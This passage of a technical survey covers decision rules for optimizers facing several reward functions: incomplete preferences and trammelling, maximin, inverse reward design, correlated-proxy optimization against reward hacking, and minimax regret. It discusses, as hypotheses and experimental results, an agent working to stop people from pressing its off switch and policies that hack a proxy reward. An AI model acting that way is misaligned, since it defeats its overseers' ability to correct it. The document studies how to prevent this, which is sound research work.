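Thornley also doubts that an agent would have a reason to fill the gaps in its own preferences. His rule already protects an agent that can foresee the later offers, and an agent that can't foresee them won't know that it has missed anything. A designer with more foresight might still complete the agent's preferences, but a designer who wanted the gaps for safety would have a reason not to. Thornley accepts that training might make the gaps hard to preserve.

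Wentworth objected that real agents seldom know which offers they will get. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. Suppose accepting B gives the practice only a 50% chance of a later offer of A. The practice then has to compare E, which scores 19 and 0, with an even chance of A or B, which has expected scores of 10.5 and 5.5. Neither is better on both scores, so they are unranked, and keeping E is not a mistake by the practice's own values.

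Thornley's reply keeps the agent from choosing dominated plans, but it also implies part of Wentworth and Lorell's conclusion. In the pizza example, the contract is an available plan that gives both men higher expected utility than the veto rule. An agent that compares whole plans by expected utility therefore has to give up the veto rule too. If it can also randomize between plans, then by the supporting-hyperplane result, any undominated plan it picks will maximize some weighted sum of the utilities.

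### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, proves that an agent can keep its preferences incomplete and still never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain that it could foresee. His rule builds on one that Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, calls strong maximality. The agent first discards every option that is worse than another, then any option that is exactly as good as a discarded one. Petersen applies this test to plans and has the agent remember its earlier options, so that at each step it also discards plans that were worse than some plan open to it before. In the souring pump, B and E both pass the test at the second step if the practice considers them alone, but the practice discards E because it remembers that E was worse than A.

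The theorems cover several ways of planning:

- An agent that knows every choice it will face, and makes a new plan at each step, reaches only outcomes that were acceptable from the start.
- The same is true when chance events intervene, if the probability of each event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it.
- An agent that reasons backwards from its last choice doesn't need that condition. Its plans stay consistent even if somebody predicts its later choices and acts on the prediction.

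Petersen assumes that the agent has precise probabilities, stable preferences and finitely many plans. He also requires Suzumura consistency, which is weaker than transitivity and forbids any cycle in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better. Petersen's agent violates separability, because what it may choose depends on options that are no longer open, so Gustafsson's argument doesn't apply to it.

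The guarantee is also limited because it excludes an outcome only if the agent could have had something better by its own utility functions. R is maximal, so an agent that is invulnerable in Petersen's sense may still choose it.

### Trammelling

Remembering past options can narrow later choices. Once the practice has given up A for B, it has to refuse E, as if it preferred B to E. After many such choices, the agent might behave as though its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this worry trammelling.

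Petersen argues that when an agent knows in advance which choices it may face, following one of several permissible plans doesn't mean it has acquired a preference for that plan. He imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule doesn't prefer the hay, because it could equally have set off for the water.

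Wentworth replied that this only moves the trammelling to the beginning. The agent picks a plan and then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. For shutdown, he cares about what the agent actually does, not what else it might have done. An agent that happened to pick a plan in which nobody presses the off switch might then work to keep people from pressing it. Petersen answered that the agent could pick differently if it faced the same menu again, which an agent with strict preferences would not do. He agreed that gaps in preferences alone don't make an agent safe to shut down, and said that Thornley's proposal adds other conditions for that purpose.

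Petersen is right that one sequence of choices doesn't reveal a complete ranking. An agent that chooses B over A today might choose A over B in a fresh decision next year, even though it doesn't rank them as equal. But Wentworth's point matters more for a single long plan that nobody can restart. If an optimizer settles all the irreversible steps when it picks its plan, gaps in its preferences will do little to make it hesitate over those steps, as a designer might hope they would.

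Petersen also considers agents that discover choices they had not thought possible. If these choices involve only options the agent already knew about, they cause no trammelling. New options can cause some, as when the practice has chosen B over A and only then learns that it could swap B for E. But if preferences are transitive, the agent can always pick freely among options that are unranked against each other and that no other option beats. Past choices can therefore settle only comparisons that involve an option worse than some other. In the booking example, the practice can always choose freely among A, B and C, however many choices it has already made.

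A further theorem applies when the options can be sorted into groups so that any two options are ranked or tied if they share a group and unranked if they do not. The agent's choice then stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are groups. The five booking options form three such groups: A and E, Q and C, and B alone. The theorem would no longer apply if the practice could also close down, which is worse than every other option on both functions. Closing would be ranked against both A and B, so it would have to share a group with each of them, but A and B are unranked and cannot be in the same group. Most admissible sets will have this problem, since some option is usually worse than two unranked ones. The theorem fits Thornley's proposal better, because his agent ranks outcomes with the same shutdown time and leaves outcomes with different shutdown times unranked. Petersen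 did not extend these results to agents that face both chance events and unforeseen choices.

### Memory and planning

An optimizer with a set-valued objective can therefore leave its preferences incomplete over a long sequence of choices without being exploited, but it has to remember the options it has turned down. It doesn't need to store an option that is worse than another stored option, because the better one already rules out everything the worse one would. If the optimizer loses this memory, it loses the protection. For example, if the partners who gave up A retire, and their successors don't know that A was ever available, the supplier can sell the successors E. An AI system has the same weakness if it restarts without its records or hands a task to a copy that lacks them.

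Planning also becomes harder. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, notes that a decision-maker who gives up separability can no longer use dynamic programming, because the right choice at a later step now depends on earlier ones. He proposes computationally tractable methods that avoid money pumps through cooperation between the decision-maker's successive selves. Even where an optimizer using maximality can work backwards, it has to keep every continuation that no other beats. Twenty successive choices between two unranked options can leave it with about a million (2²⁰) plans to compare, while a single utility function would let it keep one continuation at each step.

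It is also hard to check from outside whether the gaps have survived. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Ribeiro and Cajueiro, 2025) studies how to test whether someone's choices fit an incomplete preference when the observer can't decide which menus the person faces. Without completeness, the test becomes computationally hard. To find out whether an optimizer still treats A and B as unranked, a designer would do better to inspect its stored utility functions and its record of past options, or to offer it chosen menus in a controlled test, than to infer the answer from its ordinary behaviour.

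## Maximizing the worst case over a set of reward functions

An optimizer can avoid gaps in its ranking by giving each option a single number. Maximin uses each option's lowest score across the functions in the set, so in the booking example it picks the receptionist (C) over same-day appointments (A) and named doctors (B).

### Planning against the worst reward function

Planners usually describe a task with many steps as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, and probabilities for the next state that depend only on the current state and action. A reward function r assigns a number to each state-action pair, and a discount factor below 1 makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, possibly at random. For the practice, a state might be the number of patients waiting, and an action might be the number of same-day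 slots it releases that morning.

A policy's occupancy measure f records how often it takes each action in each state. The value f(s, a) is the discounted probability of being in state s and taking action a, summed over all time steps. The policy's expected total reward is r·f, the sum over all state–action pairs of reward times occupancy. A policy is therefore like a lottery over these pairs, and a reward function is like a utility function for those lotteries.

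With a set of possible reward functions, Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, define the maximin value as

max over f of (min over r of r·f),

where f ranges over the occupancy measures of all policies and r over the set. They assume that linear inequalities define the set, as they do when it comes from a user's stated preferences.

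For a short list of reward functions, a linear program finds the maximin policy. It makes a number δ as large as possible, subject to r·f ≥ δ for every r on the list and to linear equations that ensure some policy has the occupancy measure f. But the list can be very long. If the designer knows only a range for each of 30 rewards, the set has 2³⁰ corners, about a billion, and any of them might be the worst. Regan and Boutilier credit McMahan, Gordon and Blum (2003) with solving such problems by constraint generation, which starts with a few functions and adds others only when they matter:

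1. Solve the linear program for the current list.
2. Search the whole set for the function that gives the resulting policy its lowest reward. This is another linear program.
3. If that reward is below δ, add the function to the list and return to the first step. Otherwise stop, because no function in the set can push the policy below δ.

Suppose the practice can mix its five options, and the list starts with u1 alone. The first solution is A, with δ = 20. A scores only 1 on u2, so the planner adds u2 and solves again. The new solution is a lottery with a 9/28 chance of A and a 19/28 chance of B. The lottery scores about 7.1 on both functions and the same on every weighted average of them, so the search ends.

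Mixing is normally possible in these problems, because any mixture of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. Maximin then prefers the gamble between A and B to C, even though A and B each have a lowest score of 1. The gamble also requires commitment, because if the practice applied maximin again after the lottery had selected A, it would switch to C.

Taking the worst function separately at each step makes the calculation easier but the rule more cautious. Suppose the practice uses A one week and B the next. Its totals are 21 on u1 and 11 on u2, so its worst total is 11, which is higher than the 10 from two weeks of C. If the worst function is taken separately each week, A and B score 1 each, for a total of 2, and two weeks of C is the better plan.

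### Where to put zero

Maximin compares scores on different functions, which is why its choice changed from C to A when the designer multiplied u2 by ten. Besides a common scale it needs a common zero point, and the preferences don't supply that either. Each of the following changes leaves every preference that u1 and u2 represent as it was:

| Change | A's lowest score | B's lowest score | C's lowest score | Maximin picks |
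|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 5 | C |
| Add 10 to u1 | 1 | 10 | 5 | B |
| Add 10 to u2 | 11 | 1 | 5 | A |

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, ran into this problem when planning a robot's route. If the designer shifts each function so that a particular action scores zero, the robot takes that action unless another is better on every function. They concluded that rewards need a reference point, and compared three. Setting the reward of the starting state to zero makes the robot stay put when the functions disagree strongly. Setting the average reward from training to zero makes the robot imitate its training behaviour. The third option compares each route with the other available routes. The training average worked best in their tests, and they attributed this to the similarity between the training and test maps.

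Maximin becomes close to the unanimity rule when scores are measured as changes from a reference point. If the practice measures from the present system (Q), another option's lowest score is positive only if that option beats Q on every function. C gains 1 on each, so maximin still picks it. If the practice measures from A or B instead, maximin keeps whichever option it measures from.

Unlike the unanimity rule, maximin also chooses between improvements. Filling cancelled slots scored 14 on u1 and 4 on u2, gains of 10 and 0 over Q. C scores 5 on both, a gain of 1 on each. Maximin selects C because its lower score is 5 rather than 4, even though C is nine points worse on u1 and only one point better on u2. To use maximin this way, the designer must first decide how a point on one function compares with a point on the other.

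### Treating a reward function as evidence

Inverse reward design, introduced in 2017, was an early attempt to use maximin to guard against a faulty proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She tests it on maps of dirt and grass and writes a reward function that works there. She never thinks about lava, so her function doesn't penalize it, and a robot that optimizes the function as written may drive through it.

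Their robot instead treats Alice's function as evidence about what she wants. It assumes that she was likely to choose a proxy that led to good behaviour on the training map. If w is a candidate list of weights for the features of the terrain, its probability after seeing her proxy is proportional to

P(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w).

Here P(w) is the prior probability, φ describes the average features of the routes Alice's proxy produces in training, and β measures how good the robot thinks she is at designing rewards. Z(w) corrects for how well other proxies would have scored under the same weights. The training map has no lava, so changing the weight on lava changes none of these routes. Alice's proxy is therefore no evidence about lava, and the robot has to take seriously reward functions that penalize lava heavily as well as ones that reward it.

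The robot draws a sample of the possible reward functions and maximizes the worst case over the sample, which makes it go around the lava. A planner that maximizes expected reward acts as if the average weights were certain, so it treats lava as harmless if the possible weights on lava average to zero.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulation by counting how often a robot touched lava, which covered 5% of the test map but was absent from the training map. In the simplest version, the robot had a separate indicator for each type of terrain, and inverse reward design reliably kept it off the lava. The method also helped when two sensors that had given the same readings in training began to differ, with one registering lava as the target and the other registering it as grass. The robot headed for the target that both sensors identified.

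In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava. It saw 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the type of terrain. When Alice's proxy was a linear function of those numbers, the robot still avoided most of the danger. Every method did much worse when a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target and the proxy scored the labels. A robot that took the proxy literally did badly because the classifier could easily mistake at least one lava cell for the target. Inverse reward design had difficulty because it had to find a linear reward function that matched behaviour planned on the labels, and also work out how uncertain that function was.

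The robot planned with the worst function at each step because this proved much more reliable than using one worst function for the whole route. The limited sample probably explains the difference. With one function for the whole route, the robot is cautious about every type of terrain only if a single sampled function gives them all low weights, whereas planning step by step lets a different function give the low weight for each type. A larger sample also makes the robot more cautious. If the possible weights on lava are normally distributed around zero, the worst of 10 draws averages 1.5 standard deviations below zero, and the worst of 1,000 averages 3.2 below.

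The method does not distinguish lava from something new and good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the robot would also avoid "a giant pot of gold", and they expected that asking the designer further questions would fix this. In the follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), the robot starts with only a space of possible proxies, without Alice's estimate, as *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) explains.

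### Every reward that correlates with the proxy

A more recent method defines the set by how well its members correlate with the proxy on the state–action pairs that a reference policy visits. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) start from a reference policy, such as one that imitates human experts, and a proxy that has correlation ρ with the true reward on those pairs. The framework comes from Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan, who say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

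The set contains every reward function that has correlation ρ with the proxy, and a fixed mean and standard deviation, under the reference policy. Fixing the mean and standard deviation gives the functions a common zero, which is the reference policy's average reward, and a common unit, which is one standard deviation of reward under that policy. This scale is still a convention, since it magnifies any value that varies little under the reference policy.

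The worst function in the set has an exact formula. Liu and colleagues derive it with Lagrange multipliers, but the geometry is simple. After rescaling the proxy to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one can write every function in the set as

ρ × proxy + √(1 − ρ²) × n,

where n also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy and is uncorrelated with the proxy. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward. Its average true reward is ρP plus √(1 − ρ²) times its average of n. An adversary who wants this to be low can choose only n, and will make n low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy did.

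The damage depends on how far the two policies' occupancy measures differ. The chi-squared divergence measures this. If f is the new occupancy measure and g the reference one, both scaled to add up to 1, then

χ² = (sum of f(s, a)² / g(s, a) over all pairs) − 1.

It is zero when the two are the same, and grows when the new policy spends much of its time where the reference policy seldom went. Part of this difference only reflects a shift towards pairs with a high proxy reward, and the adversary can't exploit that part because n is uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst case is therefore

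ρP − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − P²).

Suppose the practice now offers four kinds of appointment equally often: same-day or next-week, each with a doctor or a nurse. The proxy gives 1 to both same-day kinds and −1 to both next-week kinds, and ρ is 0.6. One new policy offers same-day doctors and same-day nurses equally often. Another offers only same-day nurses. P is 1 for both policies, but χ² is 1 for the first and 3 for the second, so their worst cases are 0.6 and about −0.53. The second policy is riskier because the part of the true reward that the proxy misses might be a strong dislike of seeing nurses, and the first policy keeps the old balance between doctors and nurses.

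Laidlaw and his co-authors had already proposed a similar penalty, called occupancy-regularized policy optimization (ORPO). With the same rescaled proxy, ORPO maximizes P − √(1 − ρ²) × √χ², so it also penalizes the part of the shift that only follows the proxy. For the two policies above, this objective equals 0.2 and about −0.39. If P is positive, the ORPO objective is positive exactly when the worst case is. Both methods therefore identify the same policies as certain to beat the reference policy, but they may rank different policies best.

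Theorem 1 of the paper guarantees that if the true reward is in the set, and the new policy visits only state–action pairs that the reference policy also visits, then the new policy's true improvement over the reference policy is at least the worst case above. Under these conditions, a policy with a positive worst case can't be reward hacking, however hard the optimizer searched for it.

### Results in five environments

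Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO in five simulated tasks. In Traffic, the proxy rewards vehicle speed, while the true reward is based on commuting time. In Pandemic, the proxy leaves out the political cost of a policy. In Glucose, the proxy uses the expected cost to the patient instead of a measure of blood sugar. In Tomato, a gridworld, the proxy adds a bonus for standing at a sprinkler to the number of tomatoes watered. In the last task, a language model learns from a reward model with 70 million parameters, while one with 8 billion parameters supplies the "true" reward, though the larger model is also only a proxy, if a better one.

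The table gives true reward in each task's own units, and the worst case in standard deviations from the reference policy's average:

| Environment | True: reference | True: ORPO | True: max-min | Worst: ORPO | Worst: max-min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Glucose (true reward in thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
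| Tomato | 6.0 | 9.1 | 8.2 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-min has a better worst case than ORPO in every row. Its true reward is higher in Pandemic, where ORPO fell below the reference policy, and slightly higher in Glucose, but lower in the other three.

The language model comparison also included an ensemble, which combines several reward models into one. The ensemble raised the proxy reward most, from −0.29 to −0.17, but the true reward least, from 15.97 to 16.12. ORPO raised the proxy reward least and the true reward most. This is what one would expect if the ensemble's members share some errors, though a single task is weak evidence. Liu and colleagues note that an ensemble could also supply a better proxy for their own method.

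Theorem 1 doesn't certify that any of the five max-min policies in these experiments improves on the reference policy, because their worst cases are all negative. All five did improve on it. Copying the reference policy has a worst case of exactly 0, because every function in the set gives that policy the same average. A perfect optimizer of the max-min objective would therefore have scored at least 0, so training evidently didn't find the policy that the objective ranks highest.

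One difficulty is that the occupancy ratio f/g can't be calculated directly in large environments. Both methods train a second network to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's, and infer the ratio from its outputs. In the original ORPO code, this network hardly learned in Traffic, and its loss stayed near 1.4, the value that guessing would give. Liu and colleagues trained it much longer. With the same change, ORPO spent about half as much time in Traffic on pairs that the reference policy never visited. In Tomato, this improved ORPO had a better measured worst case than max-min (−1.09 against −1.37).

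### Choosing the correlation

The correlation ρ is unknown in practice, because nobody can observe the true reward. Liu and colleagues trained policies at a range of values of ρ and chose the value whose policy had the best worst case. The chosen values were 0.3 for Traffic, 0.7 for Pandemic, 0.9 for Glucose, and 0.4 for both Tomato and the language model. This procedure avoids using the true reward, which ORPO uses to choose its own setting, but it doesn't estimate ρ. Each value defines a different set of reward functions, and a good worst case over one set is no evidence that the true reward belongs to it.

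The results depend heavily on the choice of ρ. In Traffic, max-min earned a true reward of −750 with ρ at 0.3, but −1,313 at 0.2 and −1,034 at 0.5, both worse than the reference policy's −1,004. Across the four environments with full results, 23 of the 36 max-min settings ended below the reference policy. So did 21 of the 36 matching ORPO settings, though these covered only a narrow range of penalties. Low values of ρ did badly in Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose, even though they impose a large penalty that should keep the policy close to the reference. This again suggests a failure of training rather than of the formula.

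If people can supply the true reward for some state–action pairs, the designer can estimate ρ from that sample. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end of a confidence interval to be cautious. With 100 independent pairs and an estimate of 0.4, a 95% interval runs from about 0.22 to 0.55. This range includes both 0.3 and 0.5, which gave very different results in Traffic. Liu and colleagues also suggest choosing the policy that minimizes the greatest regret over the possible values of ρ, but they don't test this.

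### States that the reference policy never visits

The correlation, mean and standard deviation are all averages over the state–action pairs that the reference policy visits. They place no limit on the reward for a pair it never visits, so the worst function in the set can make that reward arbitrarily low. Any policy with a chance of reaching such a pair has a worst case of minus infinity, so the optimizer avoids all unvisited pairs, whether they are harmful or valuable. The published worst cases leave these pairs out.

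This protects strongly against extremal Goodhart failures, which arise among unfamiliar options. The practice would never open R, the drop-in clinic that keeps no records, however high it scored on u1. But if the practice had never employed a second receptionist, it wouldn't hire one either, although C is better than the present system on both functions. The unanimity rule allows C because u1 and u2 both assign it a score, whereas the correlated set contains functions that agree about the practice's present routine but could give C any score.

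The protection also depends on detecting unvisited pairs. In Pandemic and Glucose, the network that compares the two policies found none for any method, but Liu and colleagues warn that it may have failed to detect them. How much a little time on unvisited pairs matters depends on how low their reward can be. In Tomato, max-min spent about 1 part in 100,000 of its time on them, and the improved ORPO about 3 parts. When these pairs are counted, max-min has the better worst case only if their reward can be more than about 13,500 standard deviations below average.

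Liu and colleagues recognize that a set this broad can make a policy too cautious, and that its worst reward functions may be implausible. They argue that their adversary is more limited than one that chooses the worst reward separately in each state, because the correlation links the rewards in familiar states. Their main answer, though, is to narrow the set by assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between vehicles, with non-negative weights. The weights that fit the familiar states then also determine the reward in unfamiliar ones. The designer can also use the worst-case weights to see which features an optimizer is most likely to exploit.

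This works well when the features are right. Over the rewards built from the proxy's features, the linear version had worst cases of 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic, so improvement was guaranteed for every reward in that set. It also earned the highest true reward in Pandemic, −9.9, and came close to ORPO in Traffic. But when the adversary could use the features of the true reward, including the political cost that the proxy omits, the worst cases fell to −0.12 in Traffic and −0.17 in Pandemic.

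The linear version doesn't solve the original lava problem either. If a feature never appears under the reference policy, familiar states provide no information about its weight. The paper's method requires the reference policy to visit states varied enough to cover all the features, but a designer who forgot lava won't have listed it as a feature.

Widening the reference policy can also admit new options, but a brief trial isn't enough. Suppose each booking system is a single state–action pair and ρ is still 0.6. If the practice has had a second receptionist for 1% of the time, making the post permanent has a χ² of 99, and the worst case is positive only if the proxy rates the weeks with her at least about 8 standard deviations above average. If she has worked there half the time, a rating 0.8 standard deviations above average is enough.

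## Minimizing the greatest regret over a set of reward functions

Maximin's choice depends on where the designer puts zero on each function. Minimax regret avoids this by comparing each option with the best one available on the same function. The regret of option x on function u is

(max over y of u(y)) − u(x),

where y ranges over the menu. The rule finds each option's greatest regret over the admissible set, then chooses the option for which that number is smallest. Regan and Boutilier, in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2009), trace the rule to Leonard Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it.

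In the booking example, the best score on u1 is 20 and the best on u2 is 10:

| Option | Regret on u1 | Regret on u2 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q: present system | 16 | 6 | 16 |
| A: same-day only | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| B: named doctor | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| C: receptionist | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| E: clumsier A | 1 | 10 | 10 |

The practice picks A, although A scores 1 on u2 and the present system scores 4. The unanimity rule forbids this move, and maximin selects C. Minimax regret rules out C because C passes up 15 points on u1, and the rule counts points passed up the same as points lost. But it guarantees that, whichever function is correct, no other option would have scored more than 9 points above A.

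Comparing an option with each alternative in turn also gives its greatest regret. The pairwise maximum regret of x against y is the most by which y outscores x on any function in the set. For A it is 9 against B, 4 against C, 3 against Q and −1 against E, so A's greatest regret is 9. The negative number means A is better than E on every function. The rule never picks an option that another beats on every function, because the better option has less regret on every function.

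Lotteries reduce the greatest regret further. A lottery with a 19/28 chance of A and a 9/28 chance of B has an expected regret of about 6.1 under both reward functions. The maximin lottery gives A a 9/28 chance and B a 19/28 chance.

### Dependence on scale and on the menu

Adding a constant to a function raises its best score and every other score equally, so minimax regret doesn't require the functions to share a zero. But they must share a scale, because the rule compares a shortfall on u1 with a shortfall on u2. If the designer halves every score on u1, the greatest regrets become 7.5 for C, 8 for Q, 9 for A, 9.5 for B and 10 for E. Minimax regret now selects C, although the halved function represents the same preferences.

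One remedy is to divide each function by the range of its scores on the menu. With the original numbers, this also selects C. But adding a useless option can then change the result. If someone adds one that scores 1 on u1 and −90 on u2, the range on u2 grows from 10 to 100, A's regret there shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09, and the rule selects A. The designer could instead set the scale using a change that every function favours, for example by counting the new receptionist as one point on both, as the original table does. That is still a convention, since nothing in the partners' values makes the receptionist equally valuable on both.

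Even with a fixed scale, the comparison between two options can depend on which others are available. On the full menu, C's greatest regret is 15 and B's is 19. Without A and E, the best score on u1 falls from 20 to 5, and the greatest regret becomes 4 for B, 5 for C and 6 for Q. B now has less regret than C, although neither option's scores have changed. With u1 halved, the practice would pick C from all five options but B once A and E were gone. This violates Chernoff's condition, which requires that an option picked from a larger menu also be picked from any smaller menu that contains it.

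A defender of minimax regret can answer that regret measures missed opportunities, which depend on what was available. Regan and Boutilier count the comparison with other policies as an advantage over maximin, because minimax regret penalizes a policy on a reward function only if another policy would do better on that function. In planning, the available options are usually all the policies the agent could follow, and this set stays fixed while it plans. If a person has one correct utility function, a designer can put every candidate function on the same scale by fixing the values of two reference outcomes and asking the person about gambles between them.

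These replies work best when the set reflects uncertainty about which function is correct. If u1 and u2 are both acceptable and neither is correct, the practice could never learn that it had missed 15 points by choosing C. The numbers then measure how far an option falls short of the best one under each function, and the designer has to justify weighing those shortfalls against each other.

Menu dependence also weakens the protection against Goodhart failures. Suppose the options also include R, the drop-in clinic that keeps no records and scores 200 on u1 and −50 on u2. Every other option now has a regret of at least 180 on u1, while R's greatest regret is 60, so the rule picks R. Maximin would still pick C. If the 200 is an error and R's score should have been 20, A's greatest regret is only 9. By choosing R over A, the practice has then accepted a fall from 4 to −50 on u2 to avoid a large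 regret that came from the error.

### Planning with an imprecise reward

Regan and Boutilier apply the rule to Markov decision processes in which the designer knows how actions affect states but has only partial information about the reward. They call the result an imprecise-reward Markov decision process. The feasible reward functions form a polytope, a region with flat sides that a list of linear inequalities defines. The inequalities can come from an expert's upper and lower bounds, a user's answers to questions, or her observed behaviour. With r for a reward function and f and g for the occupancy measures of two policies, the minimax regret is

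min over f of (max over r and g of (r·g − r·f)).

One can imagine an adversary who sees the policy f, then picks the reward function r and the rival policy g that give f the greatest regret. As with maximin, the planner can generate constraints as needed, but each constraint now pairs a reward function with the best policy for that function.

This makes the search for the worst case much harder. The adversary chooses a policy as well as a reward function, so the calculation multiplies unknown rewards by unknown occupancies. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed-integer program, with a yes-or-no variable for every state–action pair, and could solve it exactly only for small problems. Regan and Boutilier (2010) cite a result by Huan Xu and Shie Mannor (2009) that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the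 problem's size. In Regan and Boutilier's 2009 experiments, an approximation that lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values was far faster, and its error in minimax regret averaged well under 10%.

### Questions that reduce regret

If the greatest regret is still too large after minimizing it, the system can ask the user for more information. *Constraint-based optimization and utility elicitation using the minimax decision criterion* (Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues, 2006) introduces two ways of choosing questions for single decisions, such as configuring a product. Regan and Boutilier adapted them to planning. Each question asks whether the reward for some action in some state is at least b, the midpoint of its current range. The user can answer by choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble, so she never has to give a number.

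The first strategy, "halve largest gap", is to ask about the reward with the widest range. The second, "current solution", is to multiply the width of each reward's range by how often the minimax-regret policy or the adversary's rival policy would collect that reward, whichever is greater, and ask about the reward with the highest product. If neither policy collects a reward, learning more about it won't reduce the regret.

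Regan and Boutilier tested both strategies on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions, so each had 50 unknown rewards. With minimax regret and the current-solution strategy, the system found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. It asked no questions about most state–action pairs and up to eight about a few important ones. At the end, the ranges still had 67.8% of their original total width, compared with 15.6% when the system halved the largest gap each time. After the first few questions, the minimax-regret system's policies also had better worst-case values than those of a system that used maximin throughout, because its questions were more informative.

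A second test involved allocating computing resources between two servers, with 90 states and 10 actions. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, fewer than one for every four of the 900 state–action pairs. The system asked questions about 12% of the pairs on average, compared with 68% for a maximin system using the same strategy.

These results assume a user with a definite reward function who answers without error. Incomplete values cause difficulty here because regret is large where the functions disagree most. In the booking example, minimax regret selects A, and the adversary replies with B and u2. If every blend of u1 and u2 is possible, asking the partners to choose between A and B removes all the regret, because either A or B is best at every weight. But if their values leave A and B unranked, they can't answer that question. Regan and Boutilier suggest taking "I'm not sure"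 to mean that the reward is very close to b. That is reasonable for near-ties, but it would turn a wide gap in the ranking into an almost exact exchange rate.

Benavent and Zanuttini (2018), in *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, openly make the same assumption, that a precise numerical reward captures what the user wants even if she doesn't know what that reward is. They propose a more natural kind of answer, in which the user says what she would do and what she hopes to achieve. Suppose a driver prefers the longer of two roads because it passes a canyon. If she only tells the navigation system to take that road, it may switch to the shorter one as soon as it can. If she adds that she wants to see the canyon, it can stay on the longer road until she has seen it. Such advice may also help a designer tell which features the admissible functions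 should disagree about.

### How many policies could be best

The adversary's rival policy is always optimal for some feasible reward function, since otherwise the adversary could choose a better policy. A planner that knew all such policies could therefore solve one small linear program for each instead of doing the hard search. Regan and Boutilier call these policies "nondominated", but in the terms used here they are E-admissible.

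Their number depends mainly on how many separate parameters of the reward are uncertain. Regan and Boutilier (2010) counted them in random problems with 64 states, using 20 problems for each reward dimension:

| Uncertain reward parameters | Mean number of policies optimal for some feasible reward | Mean time to find them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.05 | 1.1 seconds |
| 4 | 10.2 | 4.6 seconds |
| 6 | 759.6 | about 20 minutes |
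| 8 | 6,116 | about 22 hours |

The counts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 5,514 in the last row. Adding states had much less effect. When the reward depended on two attributes of the state, going from 4 states to 64 raised the mean only from about 3.5 to 11.3.

E-admissibility still rules out nearly all policies in these problems. With just two actions per state, 64 states allow 2⁶⁴ deterministic policies, or about 18 billion billion. But when a designer leaves eight parameters open, 6,116 policies remain, which is too many to review sensibly, so the designer needs a further rule for choosing among them. This is another reason to let admissible functions differ only where the values are unsettled.

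For minimax regret, a small sample of these policies is often enough. With six uncertain parameters, Regan and Boutilier's estimate of minimax regret was within 2% after 300 policies for problems with 128 states, and after 500 for those with 256. They also proved that if the best policy in the sample is within ε of the optimum for every feasible reward function, then the greatest regret of the planner's chosen policy is within 2ε of the minimum. Their *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs* (2011) added an algorithm that calculates ε as it runs. Each answer from the user shrinks the polytope, so the planner can replace policies that are no longer optimal for any feasible reward function with new ones.

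### Asking about side effects

An agent can also use regret to choose what to ask about the things it may disturb. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), consider a robot that must turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. Its model lists features of the environment, such as whether a door is open or a carpet is clean. Some features are free, meaning the robot may change them, and others are locked. The user hasn't mentioned the rest, and the robot treats these unknown features as locked until she says otherwise.

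To work out which unknown features matter, the robot first finds the best policy for each possible division of these features into free and locked ones. It keeps only the features that at least one of these policies would change. In the example, these are a carpet, two boxes and a door. A third box and another door are irrelevant because no optimal policy disturbs them. The algorithm also avoids repeated work, skipping 11 of the 16 combinations of the four relevant features.

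If the robot may interrupt the user only once, to ask about a limited number of features, it chooses the question with the smallest greatest regret. Here regret compares the question with other questions the robot could have asked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the routes save the following times over a slow route that is already known to be safe:

| Route | Features it changes | Minutes saved |
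|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | Carpet | 10 |
| Past the first box | First box, door | 8 |
| Past the second box | Second box, door | 7 |
| Around both boxes | Door | 4 |

The robot may ask about two features. If it asks about the first box and the door, the worst case is that only the carpet is free, and it misses a saving of 10 minutes. If it asks about the carpet and the door, the worst case is that the carpet is locked but the first box and the door are free. It then saves 4 minutes instead of 8, a regret of 4. No other pair has a lower worst-case regret, so the robot asks about the carpet and the door.

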